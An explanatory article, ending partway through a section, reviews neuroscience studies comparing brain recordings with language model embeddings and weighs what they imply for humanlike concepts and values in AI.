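# What the Similarity Between Brains and Language Models Implies for Humanlike Representations in AI

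## What is the argument from brain data to humanlike AI?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible next words of a text. Developers normally train it on text alone, yet when a person listens to a story and a model processes the transcript, neuroscientists can predict part of the person's brain activity from the numbers inside the model. Some researchers infer that brains and language models process language in similar ways and form similar internal representations. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, also ask whether the similarity extends to human concepts and perhaps to human values.

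### How a language model represents text

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the training procedure penalises it according to how little probability it gave to the token that did come. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Models to Study Language Processing in the Human Brain*, write the penalty as

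L = −log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, w₂, …, wₜ)

where w₁ to wₜ are the words so far and wₜ₊₁ is the word that follows. Take the text "the cat sat on the mat". A model that gave "mat" a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of about 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and a model that gave it 0.01 incurs about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the average penalty over an enormous body of text. This is next-token prediction.

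A language model processes text through a series of layers. Each token enters as a list of numbers, and each layer revises that list based on the tokens that came before. The list at a given layer is the token's embedding. Older methods such as Word2Vec gave a word the same list wherever it occurred, but in a current model the embedding of "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. In OPT, a family of openly available models used in much of this research, the smallest model has 12 layers with 768 numbers per token, and the largest has 96 layers with 12,288.

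### What brain recordings measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the oxygen level of blood, which changes a few seconds after nearby neurons become active. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes, or voxels. In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) used voxels 2.6 millimetres wide and recorded an image every two seconds. A storyteller says about five words in that time, so each image blends the responses to several words.

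Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields produced by neurons' electrical activity, millisecond by millisecond, from outside the head. Papers disagree on how precisely it locates the source. Abdou (2022), in *Connecting Neural Response measurements & Computational Models of language*, credits it with millimetre resolution, while Oota, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment*, class it among the methods with low spatial resolution. Intracranial recording uses electrodes in direct contact with the brain and is precise in both space and time, but surgeons place the electrodes only for clinical reasons, so the participants are patients.

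Much of the work focuses on the language network, a set of frontal and temporal brain areas, mainly in the left hemisphere, that respond selectively to language. Neuroscientists have not settled its exact boundaries.

### Encoding models, step by step

Researchers usually relate brain recordings to language models with an encoding model, a regression that predicts the recorded activity from a language model's embeddings. The idea predates today's language models. Abdou recounts that in 2008, Mitchell and colleagues predicted the fMRI response to a noun from statistics about which words occur near it in a large body of text.

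In a typical recent study by Antonello and colleagues, three people listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories in a scanner, which yielded roughly 33,000 measurements per voxel. The researchers ran the same stories through language models and saved each word's embedding at each layer. They resampled the embeddings to match the scanner's two-second sampling interval. Because blood flow lags behind brain activity, they entered each resampled embedding four times, with delays of two, four, six and eight seconds. They fitted a separate regression for each voxel, layer and person.

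The regression needs a list of weights w, one for each number in the delayed embeddings, such that the weighted sum Xw comes close to the voxel's measured activity y. X is a table with a row for each scan and a column for each number. Ordinary least squares picks the weights with the smallest squared error, which works well when data are plentiful. Holdgraf and colleagues (2017), in *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology*, suggest at least ten times as many data points as columns. With four delays, the smallest OPT model gives 3,072 columns and just meets that standard. The largest gives 49,152, more columns than there were scans, and least squares would then fit the noise along with the signal. Ridge regression guards against this by adding a charge for large weights. It minimises

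‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

and the solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the size of the charge. At λ = 0 this is least squares again; a large λ pulls all the weights towards zero. Researchers choose λ by trial inside the training data. *Stronger Alignment between Brain Activity and LLM Embeddings during Code Writing* (2026), a study of 23 people writing code and prose, tried twelve values between 10 and 10,000, each time fitting on four fifths of the training data and checking on the remaining fifth.

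Researchers judge the fitted weights by how well they predict the voxel's activity for a story or session left out of the fitting, measured as the correlation r between the predicted and recorded time courses. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) used eight scanning runs for fitting and the ninth for testing, and repeated this until every run had served as the test. The split has to keep whole stretches of time together. Neighbouring moments in a brain recording resemble one another, as Holdgraf and colleagues warn, so a random split puts near-copies of the test data into the training set and inflates the result. Researchers average the correlations over voxels, often divide by an estimate of the best attainable score, and report the result as a brain score.

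### Why 4% and 80% can describe the same result

Suppose an encoding model reaches r = 0.20 in some voxel. The square of 0.20 is 0.04, so the predictions account for 4% of the variance in the recording. (Even that is generous. A squared correlation ignores errors in the size and average level of the predictions. The stricter measure R² counts those errors, and on new data it can fall below zero.)

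Much of the remaining 96% may be noise from the scanner, from small head movements or from breathing and heartbeat. To estimate how much, researchers play the same story several times. An encoding model makes the same prediction on every repetition, so it can only hope to match the part of the response that repeats. The noise ceiling is the correlation that a perfect model would reach. Antonello and colleagues compute it as

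CCmax = 1 / √(1 + NP / (N × SP))

where N is the number of repetitions they average, NP is the power of the noise and SP the power of the signal. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* gives an equivalent definition: the ceiling is the square root of the share of variance that belongs to the true response. A ceiling of 0.25 therefore means that 6.25% of the variance is explainable at all. For the voxel with r = 0.20, the arithmetic comes out like this:

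| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of total variance | 0.20² | 4% |
| Share of attainable correlation | 0.20 / 0.25 | 80% |
| Share of explainable variance | 0.20² / 0.25² | 64% |

All three figures are correct. Dividing by the ceiling is also reasonable, because the raw correlation depends on how clean the test data are. By the formula above, a ceiling of 0.25 with ten repetitions implies noise 150 times as strong as the signal in a single listening. Averaging forty repetitions instead would raise the ceiling to about 0.46. The same encoding model, predicting the same brain responses, would then score about 0.37, which is still 80% of the ceiling.

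The ceiling is an estimate, and an unreliable one where the signal is weak. If chance puts the estimated ceiling of our voxel at 0.10, the model scores 200%. Antonello and colleagues handled this by raising every ceiling below 0.25 to 0.25. Other studies, Oota and colleagues report, derive the ceiling from the variability between participants instead of from repetitions. That ceiling estimates how much of one person's response could be predicted without that person's own measurements. The same percentage of the ceiling may therefore mean different things in different papers.

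### Representational similarity analysis

A second method doesn't use the regression. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* introduces it with two cities, Madison in Wisconsin and São Paulo. São Paulo is vastly larger, but we can learn little about a city's layout from its size. We can compare the two layouts by looking at where places lie relative to one another within each city.

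Representational similarity analysis applies this to patterns of activity. For every pair of stimuli i and j, the researcher computes how dissimilar the two responses are within one system, commonly as

Dᵢⱼ = 1 − corr(rᵢ, rⱼ)

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the patterns that the two stimuli evoke. This produces a square table with zeros on the diagonal, since each stimulus is identical to itself. The researcher builds one table from the brain recordings and another from the model's embeddings, and the correlation between the two tables is the score. Here is an invented example with three words. In the model, "dog" and "wolf" lie 0.2 apart, "dog" and "chair" 0.9, "wolf" and "chair" 0.8. In the brain the same distances are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.65. The brain's distances are much more bunched together, yet the two sets correlate at 0.99, because the order and relative spacing of the pairs are nearly the same.

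Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) explain in *Representational geometry* that representational similarity analysis is attractive because researchers don't have to work out which voxel corresponds to which unit of the model. The method also gives researchers less freedom than an encoding model does. Ridge regression can rely on the small part of an embedding that helps predict a voxel and give the rest almost no weight, whereas the basic form of representational similarity analysis uses the embedding without reweighting it. A language model can therefore do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

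Both methods produce a single number, which makes it easy to forget how much they leave out. xcorr's *How can a neural network be like the brain?* (2023), a researcher's blog post, jokes that they reduce a difficult philosophical question to a number where bigger is better.

### The argument in five premises

The argument from these numbers to humanlike AI, as reconstructed here, has five premises. Neuroscientists mostly debate the early premises, and the later ones come up in discussions of AI alignment.

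1. The internal states of language models predict human brain activity during listening and reading.
2. They do so because the brain and the language model both predict upcoming words.
3. The brain and the language model therefore have similar representations.
4. Language models therefore have human concepts.
5. Language models therefore share human values, or people can easily point them at human values.

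Each of the five claims can fail separately. The safest is that model states predict brain activity. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) calls language models "the best current models of the human language network", but they may still leave much of the activity unexplained.

Shared word prediction may explain the fit between language models and brain data, but there could be another explanation. Perhaps any good summary of what words mean will predict activity in brain areas that respond to meaning. In 2008, Mitchell and colleagues got above-chance predictions from word statistics, without any next-word training. Researchers have also built encoding models on BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides.

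Researchers who use encoding models disagree about whether a good fit shows similar representations. If an encoding model accurately predicts responses to a range of new stimuli, Antonello and colleagues write, "that model must use similar representations to the brain". In *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, a tutorial on the same technique, Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025) conclude only that some of the information in the features is also present in the brain activity. The procedure supports this weaker conclusion, because finding useful regression weights shows that the information can be extracted, but the researcher adds those weights.

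Even if a language model and the brain represent language similarly, the model's representations might fall short of human concepts. Here, a concept sorts things into a category and supports inferences about them across contexts. Xie and Alanwar hold that text contains the relations among words but leaves out the perceptual content that a listener brings to them. They compare a text-trained model to a person born blind, whose knowledge of how animals look agrees with sighted people's on most dimensions but diverges on colour. They also cite others who think that relations among internal states are a large part of meaning. On that view, the gap between the model's representations and human concepts is narrower.

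The last step, from representing human values to sharing them, is the largest leap, because a person can know exactly what a neighbour values without valuing it too. A weaker version of the argument claims only that people could easily direct a model toward human values. This version avoids the objection, but it assumes that someone can find the right concept inside the model and make the model act on it.

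If a step in the argument fails, the brain recordings don't support the conclusion, but it could still be true. Language models might have human concepts even if every encoding result turned out to be an artefact, and psychologists can test for concepts through behaviour, without brain scans.

### Three meanings of "humanlike"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "humanlike", which can mean that two systems carry the same information, organise it in the same way, or use it in the same way. Grammatical number is a simple example. If a researcher can tell from a brain recording whether a person has just heard "dog" or "dogs", and can tell the same from a language model's embedding, then both systems carry the same information. If both also represent "dogs" as closer to "cats" than to "dog", they share some organisation. And if both use that information to determine whether the next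 verb is "run" or "runs", they share a use.

Encoding models provide evidence of shared information, but researchers have to rule out the possibility that a feature predicts brain activity only because it correlates with another feature. Dupré la Tour and colleagues show this with brain recordings from people watching film clips. Labels for the objects and actions on screen predicted activity in early visual areas, which respond to simple properties such as motion, because the labels correlated with motion in the clips. Once the researchers added measurements of motion to the regression, the labels predicted activity only in areas that respond to categories of things.

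Representational similarity analysis gives evidence about whether two systems organise their representations similarly, at least for the stimuli in the experiment, but it does not settle how either system works. Grujičić argues in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that a vision network could have a high similarity score and still recognise objects by a different mechanism from the brain's.

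Testing for shared use requires a different sort of experiment. According to *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024), an internal state counts as a representation of something only if later processes in the system use the information it carries. Statistical dependence can't establish this, because an activity pattern may correlate with both a stimulus and a response without contributing to the response. Researchers need to change the state and see whether the behaviour changes. In a language model, they can edit the embedding for "dogs" and check which verb follows, but they can't intervene that precisely in a healthy human listener.

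This matters for the five premises because having a concept or a value depends largely on how it is used. A concept has to support inferences, and a value has to affect what its holder does. The two standard methods measure information and organisation, so the later steps of the argument need evidence beyond brain scores.

### Why alignment researchers care

Developers who want an AI system to pursue something people want, such as human health, would like to know what inside the system represents human health. If the system uses concepts foreign to people, there may be nothing inside it that corresponds. Alignment researchers call the search for such correspondences ontology identification. Joseph Emerson (2024), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Have Brain-like Representations?*, a literature review on the online forum LessWrong, gives this as a reason to study the neural evidence, because strongly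 overlapping representations might make it much easier to map human values and intentions onto what a model knows. Emerson adds that the evidence bears on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that the world's structure leads many kinds of learning systems to the same high-level concepts, and that it might also help with more speculative projects, such as using recordings of human brains to steer a model's internal states.

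Emerson concluded that the data provide only weak evidence that brains and current AI systems naturally converge on common representations, and would hesitate to base any major decision on them. The main reasons were that researchers had focused on predicting brain activity and neglected explaining it, and that similarity measures could give very different answers after small changes in their definitions or in the stimuli sampled. Emerson was most persuaded by experiments that use a model to pick new stimuli, which then drive or suppress a person's brain activity as predicted.

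The verdict is one reader's, from November 2024, and Emerson called the selection of literature very incomplete. Much of the criticism in the review concerned vision models, so it is less relevant to language than the title suggests. The review also argues that even if the convergence is real, a model could still have a mixture of brainlike and unbrainlike representations, and someone who examined only the parts that match human concepts would miss whatever the model does with the rest.

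## What did the studies that reported convergence find?

Most of the case for convergence began with three papers from 2021 and 2022. Earlier researchers had usually tested one or a few language models against a single set of brain recordings, so they could show that a model fitted the recordings but not explain why. The three papers used different recordings and different models, and all three gave word prediction a central role.

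### Word prediction and brain scores

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 language models. The simplest, such as GloVe, give each word one fixed embedding, as Word2Vec does. Others were recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and update a running summary as they go. Most were transformers, the design behind current language models, in which a word's embedding can draw directly on any other word the model has access to. The transformers included BERT and several versions of GPT-2, a next-word predictor from 2019.

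The researchers took recordings from three existing experiments and used only the voxels, electrodes or regions in each person's language network. They fitted a regression on 80% of the material, tested it on the other 20%, and reported the score of each model's best layer as a share of the noise ceiling. GPT2-xl, the largest version of GPT-2, did best overall. The last column below multiplies GPT2-xl's score by the ceiling to approximate the raw correlation.

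| Recordings | Participants | Material | Noise ceiling | GPT2-xl, share of ceiling | Raw correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fMRI, reading | 10 | 627 sentences from short passages | 0.32 | close to 100% | about 0.32 |
| Intracranial, reading | 5 | 52 sentences of eight words | 0.17 | close to 100% | about 0.17 |
| fMRI, listening | 5 | stories of about five minutes | 0.20 | 32% | about 0.06 |

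The paper's best-known claim, that the top models explain nearly all the explainable variance in responses to sentences, comes from the first two rows. For stories, 32% of the attainable correlation is only about 10% of the explainable variance. Schrimpf and colleagues suggest that stories may need longer-range context than the models could handle. The ceilings are also rough, because the researchers estimated them by predicting one participant's responses from the others' and then extrapolating from only five participants to an infinite number.

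Schrimpf and colleagues then asked what the high-scoring models had in common. They froze each model, fitted a simple readout to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles, and compared its success with the model's brain score. Across the 43 models, the correlation was 0.44. Success at other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another, did not correlate with brain scores. Models that predicted words well were also better at predicting how long people take to read each word of a story (r = 0.67). Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system is "optimized for predictive processing" in order to extract meaning. However, a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in brain scores between models, so the rest could have other causes.

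The same paper found evidence of one of those causes. An untrained GPT2-xl, with random weights, averaged about 51% of the ceiling across the three datasets. Random word vectors of the same size scored below 15%, so the number of features can't fully explain the result. The researchers guessed that even an untrained transformer blends each word with its neighbours over several time spans, and that this average resembles something the brain computes. They compared the architecture to what evolution supplies before a child starts learning.

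The 43 models differed in size, design and training text, so nobody could be certain that word prediction caused the correlation. Schrimpf and colleagues wanted to retrain many models from scratch under controlled conditions but considered it too expensive. Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, did this with small models. They trained 36 transformers, of 4 to 12 layers each, on the same 278 million words of Dutch Wikipedia. Half learned to predict the next word and half, like BERT, to fill in hidden words. The researchers saved every model at about 100 points during training, which gave them 32,400 sets of embeddings, and compared these with fMRI and MEG recordings from 102 Dutch speakers reading isolated sentences.

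Brain scores rose as the models got better at predicting words. The correlation was 0.57 for fMRI and 0.77 for MEG, and in the models' middle layers it exceeded 0.8 for both. To separate accuracy from the other properties that change with it, Caucheteux and King trained a second program to predict a brain score from a model's properties, then scrambled one property at a time. Scrambling word-prediction accuracy worsened the program's predictions the most, more than scrambling the amount of training, the number of layers or the training task. This analysis is better evidence than the correlation of 0.44 because the models shared a training text and varied in known ways. But the accuracy measure also covers models that fill in blanks, so the result applies to word prediction in general, not *next*-word prediction in particular.

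The scores averaged only 0.048 for fMRI and 0.041 for MEG across the whole brain, without repeated presentations to reduce the noise. The researchers estimated ceilings of 0.060 for fMRI and 0.020 for MEG, so the MEG score was about twice its ceiling. A language model can exceed this kind of ceiling, which also comes from other participants' recordings. Untrained models scored about 0.02 on both.

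Next-word models fit fMRI best when they got 32% of words right, and MEG best when they got 43% right. The most accurate models got 46% right and had significantly lower brain scores, which is what "partially" in the title refers to. Caucheteux and King speculate that these models had specialised too far in an objective that covers only some of what the brain does with language.

### Activity before the word arrives

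A correlation across models is indirect evidence about the brain. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) looked for prediction directly in brain recordings.

In an initial behavioural experiment, volunteers worked through the transcript of a 30-minute podcast and guessed each upcoming word, with 50 people guessing every word. On average, 28% of them guessed correctly, while always guessing "the" would be right 6% of the time. GPT-2 tended to give higher probabilities to the words that people found more predictable (r = 0.79), and its top guess matched the most popular human guess about half the time.

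These volunteers were trying to predict, which ordinary listeners may not do. So the researchers played the podcast to nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain, without telling them to predict anything. Of 1,339 electrodes, 160 in the left hemisphere responded reliably to individual words. The researchers fitted a separate encoding model for each of these electrodes at each of 161 time points, from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after. The models performed best 150 to 200 milliseconds after the word began, but they were already above chance 800 milliseconds before it began.

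This result did not depend on GPT-2's embeddings. A GPT-2 embedding carries information about earlier words, so it could match earlier brain activity even if the brain predicted nothing. The researchers therefore used GloVe embeddings, which don't change with context. Even these could match earlier activity without prediction, because neighbouring words are related. Someone who has just heard "happy", for example, is more likely than usual to hear "birthday" next. To address this, the researchers repeated the analysis with an arbitrary random vector for each word, removed word pairs that occurred more than once, and tested whether the upcoming word still improved the encoding model when it already included the previous word. The early effect remained each time. Their signal processing also spreads activity backwards in time, but by 93 milliseconds at most.

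When GPT-2 guessed wrong, activity before the word began carried information about the word GPT-2 had expected, and activity afterwards carried information about the word the patients heard. If the patients' brains were only responding to what had already been said, it is less obvious why the earlier activity would carry information about a wrong guess. Other researchers have since reanalysed this earlier activity and dispute that it shows prediction.

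Goldstein and colleagues claimed that brains and language models share three principles. The first is that both continuously predict the next word. The second is that both compare the prediction with the word that arrives. Brain activity before a word was higher when GPT-2's prediction was confident, and about 400 milliseconds after the word began it was higher when GPT-2 had given that word a low probability. The third is that both represent words in context. GPT-2's embeddings predicted activity at 208 left-hemisphere electrodes, including 71 where GloVe's embeddings did not. When the researchers swapped the embeddings of "monkey" from two different sentences, the encoding model got substantially worse, so the advantage came from what the word meant at that point in the story.

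Goldstein and colleagues made a claim about what the brain and transformers compute, and left open how they do it. They did not claim that the brain works like a transformer. A transformer processes many words in parallel, whereas a listener hears them one at a time, and the paper called transformers biologically infeasible.

GPT-2 learns to predict only the next word, but people may anticipate further ahead, such as where a sentence is heading. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, tested this with fMRI recordings of 304 people who listened to short stories averaging about 26 minutes. Predictions of brain activity from GPT-2's embeddings alone correlated with the recordings at up to 0.23, or 60% of the ceiling, in a strip of the temporal lobe. The researchers then added the embeddings of seven upcoming words. If the brain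 already represents roughly what is coming and GPT-2's current embedding doesn't, this should improve the predictions.

Adding upcoming words improved brain scores by 23% on average, and the gain was largest when the window of added words ended eight words ahead, or about three seconds. Adding random vectors instead gave no improvement. Words that GPT-2 generated as a continuation gave a similar but smaller improvement, which fits the idea that listeners represent likely upcoming words, not the actual ones. Frontal and parietal areas seemed to represent words slightly further ahead than temporal areas did, with a difference of 0.9 words between one frontal and one temporal area. fMRI is also imprecise for this question, since three seconds covers only about two successive images.

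Caucheteux and colleagues present these results as support for predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input at several levels of detail. The results are equally evidence of a difference between brains and GPT-2. When the researchers retrained GPT-2 to predict the next word and also its own middle-layer embedding of a word eight positions ahead, the model's fit to frontal and parietal areas improved by a little over 2%.

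### Layers, listeners and languages

In 2025 Goldstein and colleagues compared the order of a model's layers with the timing of brain activity, again using intracranial recordings from people listening to a 30-minute story. The deeper the layer, the later the brain activity its embeddings predicted best, most clearly in Broca's area, a left frontal region long associated with language. The similarity is in the order of the steps, which are spread over fractions of a second in the brain and over layers in the model. A transformer has no comparable time course, because it runs through all its layers for a word in one quick computation.

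Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the noise in brain recordings. Surgeons place electrodes in different spots in every patient, so researchers can't simply average recordings across patients. The team instead looked for a small set of response patterns shared by eight people who had heard the same podcast, along with a conversion between those patterns and each person's electrodes. They then rebuilt each person's recordings from the shared patterns alone. The average correlation between predicted and recorded activity rose 37%, from 0.188 to 0.257, which means the variance explained rose from about 3.5% to 6.6%. The correlation rose because the rebuilt recordings contained less noise and less activity peculiar to one person, not because the language model had become more brainlike. The brain activity that language models predict therefore seems to be largely what listeners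 share.

Nearly all of this research used English or a few other well-studied languages, and a good fit might have depended on something particular to them, such as English word order. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* used brain recordings of 49 English speakers, 35 Chinese speakers and 29 French speakers listening to an audiobook of *The Little Prince* in their own language. The researchers first compared three BERT models with each other, each trained on only one of the languages. After they rotated one model's embeddings to line up with another's, the embeddings of matching sentences in the story correlated at 0.115 on average, and at 0.154 in the later middle layers, relative to untrained models. That similarity is modest, but the models had no training text in common.

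They then fitted encoding models to people who had listened in one language and used them to predict the brain activity of people who had listened in another. The predictions were only slightly worse than within a language, and the drop was clearest in areas that process speech sounds. The models predicted almost the same areas well in both cases. A further experiment used a single BERT model trained on about 100 languages and replaced the text in the listener's own language with a translation. For English speakers, translations into German and other Germanic languages gave better predictions than translations into distant languages. Some of what the encoding models capture is therefore specific to a language or its relatives, although the researchers note that they translated from English, which may have favoured languages of similar structure.

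De Varda and colleagues extended the approach to 21 languages in *A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain* (*Nature Neuroscience*, November 2026). According to Veerakone's MIT News article *Many languages, one common neural code* (2026), the researchers used multilingual models to put sentences from every language into one numerical code, then built encoding models to predict brain scans from that code. The main result, as neuroscientist Samuel Nastase summarized it in his review of the 2025 preprint (*Open reviews*, 2025), is that an encoding model fitted to brain responses in one language also predicts responses in another without further fitting.

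That only works if the multilingual model gives similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings in, say, Korean and Spanish, and the brains of Korean and Spanish speakers respond to those meanings in similar ways. The study is mostly evidence about the similarity between speakers' brains, with the language model used as a common basis for comparing them. It also narrows down what brains and models share. Sounds, scripts and word order differ between languages, so whatever carries over probably has a lot to do with meaning. Veerakone writes that systems like ChatGPT and Claude interpret language much as the human brain does, but the transfer of an encoding model isn't enough to establish that.

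### Sentences that drive or suppress the language network

All the experiments so far predicted responses to material chosen for other reasons. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) instead used a model's predictions to choose the material. They recorded fMRI responses to 1,000 varied sentences and fitted an encoding model based on GPT-2 to predict how strongly the language network would respond to each one. They then used the model to search for new sentences that should produce an especially strong or weak response, and showed these to new participants.

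As predicted, the sentences picked to drive the language network produced strong responses, and the ones picked to suppress it produced weak ones. This is a harder test than predicting held-out sentences from the same collection. Searching for extremes favours sentences unlike those the encoding model was fitted on, and a model that relies on some accident of its training sentences will tend to get these wrong. The responses also came from new participants, so the model had not merely captured how a few individuals respond.

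Among the chosen sentences, the researchers found that surprise and well-formedness mattered most to the response. The language network generally responds little to plain, predictable sentences and more to unusual ones that are still recognisable as language. The experiment measured only the overall strength of the response, one number per sentence, so it shows that GPT-2's embeddings contain enough information to control how strongly the language network responds. It is weaker evidence that the brain and the model organise the meanings of those sentences in the same way. The experiment also manipulated the stimulus rather than a representation inside the brain.

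### The positive case in 2026

The most thorough recent defence of convergence is *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (Nastase, Zada and colleagues, *Neuron*, October 2026). Three of its four authors also worked on the 2022 podcast study. Nastase and colleagues argue mainly against the tradition in linguistics, associated with Noam Chomsky, that explains language by rules operating on symbols such as "noun" and "verb phrase". They argue that two principles let language models succeed without such rules, and that the brain relies on both.

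The first principle is that a single high-dimensional space holds every kind of linguistic structure. A language model represents features such as "plural" or "subject" in patterns across many units, and in the distances and directions between those patterns, rather than in any one unit. As evidence that the brain does something similar, Nastase and colleagues point out that neuroscientists have spent decades looking for separate areas for grammar and word meaning, and that recent studies find both throughout the language network. They also describe an experiment that used electrodes in patients' brains to record activity during about 100 hours of natural conversation. The internal states of Whisper, a model that turns speech into text, predicted this activity far better than hand-made labels such as phonemes and parts of speech. Researchers could partly recover those categories from Whisper's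 internal states, although nobody had built them in.

According to the second principle, both systems learn language from its statistical patterns in context, and prediction drives the learning. This is clearly true of language models, since developers train them that way. The evidence for the brain is thinner. Infants are sensitive to statistical patterns, and Nastase and colleagues cite the brain activity before word onset, but they acknowledge that researchers are still working out how far prediction drives children's language learning.

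They also concede that the meaning of the pre-onset activity is in dispute. An encoding model fitted to activity before a word does not carry over to activity after it, though one might expect it to if the brain had simply activated the upcoming word early. Nastase and colleagues reply that the brain probably anticipates a range of features of the likely next words, rather than one specific word. That is plausible, and closer to how a language model spreads probability over its vocabulary. But it also makes the prediction hypothesis harder to refute, because a successful transfer would presumably have counted as evidence for it too.

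Nastase and colleagues are more careful than their predecessors about what an encoding model can prove. Like Dupré la Tour and colleagues, they take a good fit as evidence of shared information, but not, by itself, of a similar architecture or algorithm. They argue that brains and language models have converged on "a similar representational format", a distributed code in many dimensions. This is a fairly weak form of similarity. By their own account, such codes are nearly everywhere in the brain, including areas for vision and movement, and two systems could use the same format for quite different contents.

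The paper also makes the bolder claim that language models learn a geometry of meaning close enough to ours for people and models to understand each other. This would support the third premise of the argument, that brains and models have similar representations, much more directly than a shared format does. But part of the evidence for it is that language models can hold a humanlike conversation, which is behavioural evidence that we would have without any brain recordings.

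Nastase and colleagues list many differences between language models and people. A person would need thousands of years to read the text used to train recent GPT models, although experiments with less text suggest that a model can learn grammar from roughly the amount of language a child hears. A transformer has exact access to thousands of earlier tokens, while a listener has to condense each sentence before the next one arrives. Most language models learn from text alone and cannot influence which text they receive. An infant can look, reach, babble and see how people react, and wants things from them, such as attention and food. Nastase and colleagues suspect that models will form more humanlike representations as they become more embodied and social, which implies that they consider the match with current models incomplete.

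## Do the brain and language models share the goal of predicting the next word?

Premise 2 of the argument is that language models fit brain activity because both predict upcoming words. The claim that the brain predicts words can mean three things. It can mean that the brain responds differently to predictable and unpredictable words, that it activates information about a word before the word arrives (pre-activation), or that it learns language with the same objective as a language model, adjusting itself to improve its next predictions.

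The evidence gets weaker in that order, and the argument for humanlike representations depends on the shared objective. A table of how often each English word follows each other word is sensitive to predictability, and a phone keyboard suggests "Liberty" after "Statue of" before anyone has typed it, but nobody would infer that either has a human understanding of statues. A shared learning objective would give a reason to expect similar representations. If some way of representing language is especially good for predicting words, learning could push both systems towards it, though they could still find different solutions. Without a shared objective, the argument needs another explanation of the fit between brains and models, one that also implies similar representations.

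### The brain is sensitive to predictability

Few researchers dispute that the brain predicts upcoming words. They usually measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, −log p(word | previous words), which is also the quantity a language model is trained to minimize. People read surprising words more slowly, and these words evoke a larger N400, a voltage change at the scalp about 400 milliseconds after the word begins. In *Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension* (2026), surprisal helped predict activity in the language network of eight people listening to stories, even after the researchers removed the part of surprisal that tracked the rate of words.

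A brain response that comes after a word may have little to do with having predicted it, though. *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) points out that an unexpected word is often also harder to fit into the sentence, and that surprisal began as a measure of that difficulty. The N400 is ambiguous too. *Tracking Lexical and Semantic Prediction Error Underlying the N400* describes one computational model in which it reflects an error in predicting meaning, and another in which it reflects the amount of meaning-related activity a word sets off.

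Press coverage often treats the different claims as one. FAU's *Language processing Human brain and AI both work with predictions* (2026), a press release from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, announced proof that the brain predicts word sequences in a similar way to language models. The evidence was that brain responses were weaker for more likely words and that activity rose before a word began. The weaker responses show that the brain is sensitive to how likely a word is, and the rise might show pre-activation, but neither shows how the brain learned the language.

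### Does the brain activate words in advance?

To show pre-activation, researchers need to find traces of a word in brain activity before the person hears it. Goldstein and colleagues reported such traces in their 2022 podcast study. An encoding model given a word's embedding could predict brain activity up to two seconds before the word began, and it did this better when the word was predictable from its context. Schönmann and colleagues call these two findings the proposed hallmarks of prediction.

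Words carry information about the words before them, so the regression can make the brain appear to predict the next word even when it doesn't. Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, a commentary on the new study, gives the example "Statue of Liberty". Suppose a listener's brain only responds to each word as it comes. Half a second before "Liberty", it is responding to "Statue". A researcher then uses the regression to estimate that earlier activity from the embedding of "Liberty". Because "Statue of" often precedes "Liberty", the regression can learn to produce the response to "Statue" whenever it receives "Liberty", even though the brain did not predict "Liberty".

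A hypothetical example illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose a feature of each word correlates at 0.4 with the same feature of the previous word, and at 0.2 with the brain's response to the word it belongs to. If there is no other connection, the feature will correlate with the brain's response to the previous word at 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. With tens of thousands of words, researchers can easily tell that correlation from zero.

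Schönmann and colleagues first checked that the hallmarks appear in MEG, using recordings of three people who had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories, about 85,700 words. Embeddings of upcoming words predicted earlier activity in all three listeners, whether the embeddings came from GPT-2, from GloVe, or from assigning each word a random vector. The researchers counted a word as predictable if it was GPT-2-xl's top guess. In the periods before onset when predictability made a significant difference, the correlation between predicted and recorded activity was 17%, 25% and 46% higher for predictable words in the three listeners, though the absolute differences were tiny (0.004, 0.006 and 0.011).

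Next they replaced the brain with what they call passive control systems, which contain the stimulus and all its regularities but compute nothing about what comes next, and so cannot predict it. If the hallmarks also appear in these systems, prediction isn't needed to produce them.

In one analysis, the researchers took out the MEG signal and put in the GloVe vector of whichever word the narrator was saying at each moment. The vectors of upcoming words predicted the vectors of earlier words, and did so better for predictable words. GloVe's fixed vectors can't anticipate anything. (The researchers also tried GPT-2's embeddings, but those are not passive, since GPT-2 does predict.)

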